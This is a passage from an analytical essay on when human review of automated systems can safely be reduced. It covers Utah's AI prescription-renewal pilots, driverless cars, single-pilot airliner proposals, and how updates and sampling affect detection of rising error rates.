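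The same calculation is discouraging where a single failure can kill. An architect of driver-assistance software interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would require 10,000 cars to run day and night for more than three years without a failure. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on simulation and analysis, where Thompson's doubt about whether a test can include what its designers didn't foresee also applies.

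The formula also requires knowing which decisions are wrong. In practice, the office may compare the software's decisions with officers' decisions and count the disagreements. Suppose the software gets 300 claims wrong and the officers, who read the same incomplete files, make the same mistake on 200 of them. If the officers make no other mistakes, the comparison shows only 100 disagreements. The software's error rate appears to be 1% when it is 3%, and review can't correct the shared errors either.

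Some objections to ending human review don't depend on e. Even if e were zero, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would want a human judge, and a claimant hurt by the rule about arrears would want someone who could make an exception.

### Utah's prescription trials

Utah is testing how to end review in stages. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. A state office can temporarily waive rules that block such trials. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

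The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how doctors' checks on an automated system for renewing prescriptions would decrease. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and then either approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. Utah has since approved similar plans for two other companies, Legion and Nolla Health. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for Legion, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes those for Nolla.

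| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews common drugs | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments |
| Doctor approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

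Published accounts of the Doctronic plan differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second stage, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that stage.

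Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no numerical pass mark. Legion's plan requires an agreement rate above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second. These thresholds are demanding, but the samples are small. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, and the true rate of disagreement might still be above 3%. If a dangerous mistake occurred once in 10,000 renewals, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none in the first 1,250.

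Doctronic's results for the first five months appeared in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

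Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first doctor or a second one considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Accepting either doctor's approval gives the AI two chances to pass. Even so, 97% would fall short of Legion's first pass mark, although the two systems handle different drugs and the figures may not be directly comparable.

It is also unclear how many of the disagreements were errors by the AI. The doctor who asked for a blood test may have been too careful, while a doctor who saw the AI's recommendation first may have agreed too easily. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed whatever it failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state also considered making access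 to the patient's existing health record a condition of the trial. A record could reveal a problem the patient forgot to mention, and so help avoid errors that the AI and the doctor would otherwise share.

State officials decide when each stage begins. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which has only an advisory role, learned of the agreement after the state had made it. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. The state refused because a doctor was still checking every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That is a good reason to continue the first stage, but it has little bearing on whether to begin the second. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to renewals without a doctor's review at the time, partly because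 a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

If the company breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement ends. The state can also cancel it at any time for any reason. Either way, the ordinary rules apply again, so human review returns without a new law. This is a sensible feature of a temporary waiver that a permanent change in the law might not have.

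As of August, Doctronic was still in the first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the trial, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefits. The trial has shown how a state can plan to end review, but it hasn't yet tested what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal.

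### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis already carry passengers. When a taxi gets stuck, it may request guidance from company staff over a remote link, but no one supervises each turn. In a car with driver-assistance software, by contrast, the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver since 2014. Rules that took effect in 2018 added permits for testing without one and for offering the cars to the public. Under these rules, a company had to test its cars and certify that it was satisfied they were safe for public roads, but there was no maximum crash rate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average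 includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from the self-driving car company Waymo. Its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found more than 80% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Although Waymo did the study itself, outsiders can check much of the data because American companies must report crashes to a federal regulator. The mileage was too low to show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, and it would take about 300 million miles without a death to be confident that a system's rate was below one per 100 million.

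California has also brought back human supervision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, the state suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

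Pulling over after a crash is usually the right thing to do, but it was disastrous when a Cruise car did it with a person underneath. If a human driver had done this, the state might have suspended one licence. Cruise's cars shared their software, so any of them might have done the same, and it made sense to suspend them all.

### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners in Europe need two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for two hours or more at a time. The second pilot does much of what a reviewer does, checking the first pilot's decisions and taking over if he falls ill. Under the proposal, a person would still be at the controls, so the machine would not be deciding alone, but better automation would have to replace some of the second pilot's work.

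The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires flying with one pilot at the controls to be at least as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a large survey, industry interviews and two flight simulator experiments. In one scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

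Automating the way pilots monitor each other also proved difficult. An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues examined sensors such as eye trackers and heart monitors, but these were not accurate enough to match that. A pilot can see that the other is sweating or giving illogical commands, and can ask what is wrong.

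EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This doesn't prove that one pilot would be less safe. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well some of the planned systems would work because the manufacturers had not provided details. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, as the argument from limited capability would require.

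EASA now wants new cockpit technology to be proven beneficial in ordinary two-pilot flights first, so that regulators can collect real evidence while someone is still there to catch mistakes. But a system may work well partly because the second pilot makes up for its faults, so the results won't fully show how it would perform without a second pilot.

EASA will decide on reduced-crew operations with the help of a group of experts and after a public consultation, according to its *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency has postponed the decision from 2027 to 2030. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Its members have jobs at stake, but on the present evidence it agrees with the regulator.

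During a flight, the resting pilot would have to return if something went wrong. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so she should not take control or join in decisions immediately. Several pilots in the experiments considered a fixed recovery time unrealistic, and Rutten and colleagues expect that many would not obey one in an emergency. An arrangement that depends on a person taking over has to allow time for her to become fit to do so, as well as time for her to arrive.

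A regulator can also bring back the second pilot permanently. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, which affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules. An arrangement that is safe on paper can fail because people ignore its conditions, so a regulator that relaxes review has to keep checking the operators as well as the machines.

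### When the system or its surroundings change

A good record shows how one version of a system performed under particular conditions. If the supplier replaces the model, that record does not cover the software the office now uses.

After doctors called many of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but a system that refers fewer cases may also miss some that needed a doctor. The agreement anticipates regular updates, yet it measures its stages by number of patients, regardless of which version of the system handled them. If the company changed the system after 240 patients, the next ten would hardly be enough to test the new version.

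The company also hopes to add new drugs, perhaps including injectable ones. A record of renewing blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of how reliably the tool would renew those. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which vendors may be able to change a tool substantially after approval without the same scrutiny.

An update that reduces total errors can still make some people worse off. Suppose the old benefits software got 200 claims wrong and the new version gets 100 wrong, but 60 of those are claims the old version handled correctly. The office should probably switch, but doing so creates new problems for 60 families, and the officers may still be looking for the old mistakes.

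After each update, the office can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims and check only those where they differ, instead of starting again. If they differ on 150 claims, an officer can check these in a few days and learn which version is more accurate overall, though she won't find errors that both versions make. The office could then bring back full review for a few weeks if the change was large, or check a bigger sample if it was small.

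Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. A factory might close, and hundreds of its workers might claim benefits after receiving a type of redundancy payment that was rare in the software's earlier cases. A driverless taxi with a long record in Phoenix has rarely driven on ice. California's permits address this by specifying where and in what conditions a company's cars may drive, and the company needs approval to go beyond those limits.

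Sampling is slow to catch a rise in the error rate. Suppose an AI system renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, and doctors check 5% of them and bring back full review if they find at least three errors in a month's sample. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, about 60 patients will get a wrong decision in the first month, but there is a 42% chance that the sample of 100 will contain fewer than three errors. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but would also cause more false alarms. The three-error rule already brings back full review unnecessarily in about 8% of months when the error rate is still 1%.

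Past performance best supports ending review when decisions are frequent and errors appear quickly and can be corrected. Benefit payments based on typed payslips come fairly close to meeting these conditions, provided that the office tests each update. Past performance gives much weaker support when the system changes every month or its worst failures are too rare to appear in any sample.

Bringing back review also requires people who can still do it. If the benefits office dismisses its officers when the software's error rate falls below the break-even point, it can't restore 830 hours of skilled checking the day after a bad update. Officers can stay in practice by calculating a few hundred randomly chosen claims each year without seeing the software's answer. Their calculations also give the office an estimate of the software's error rate that doesn't depend on how readily officers agree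 with the software.
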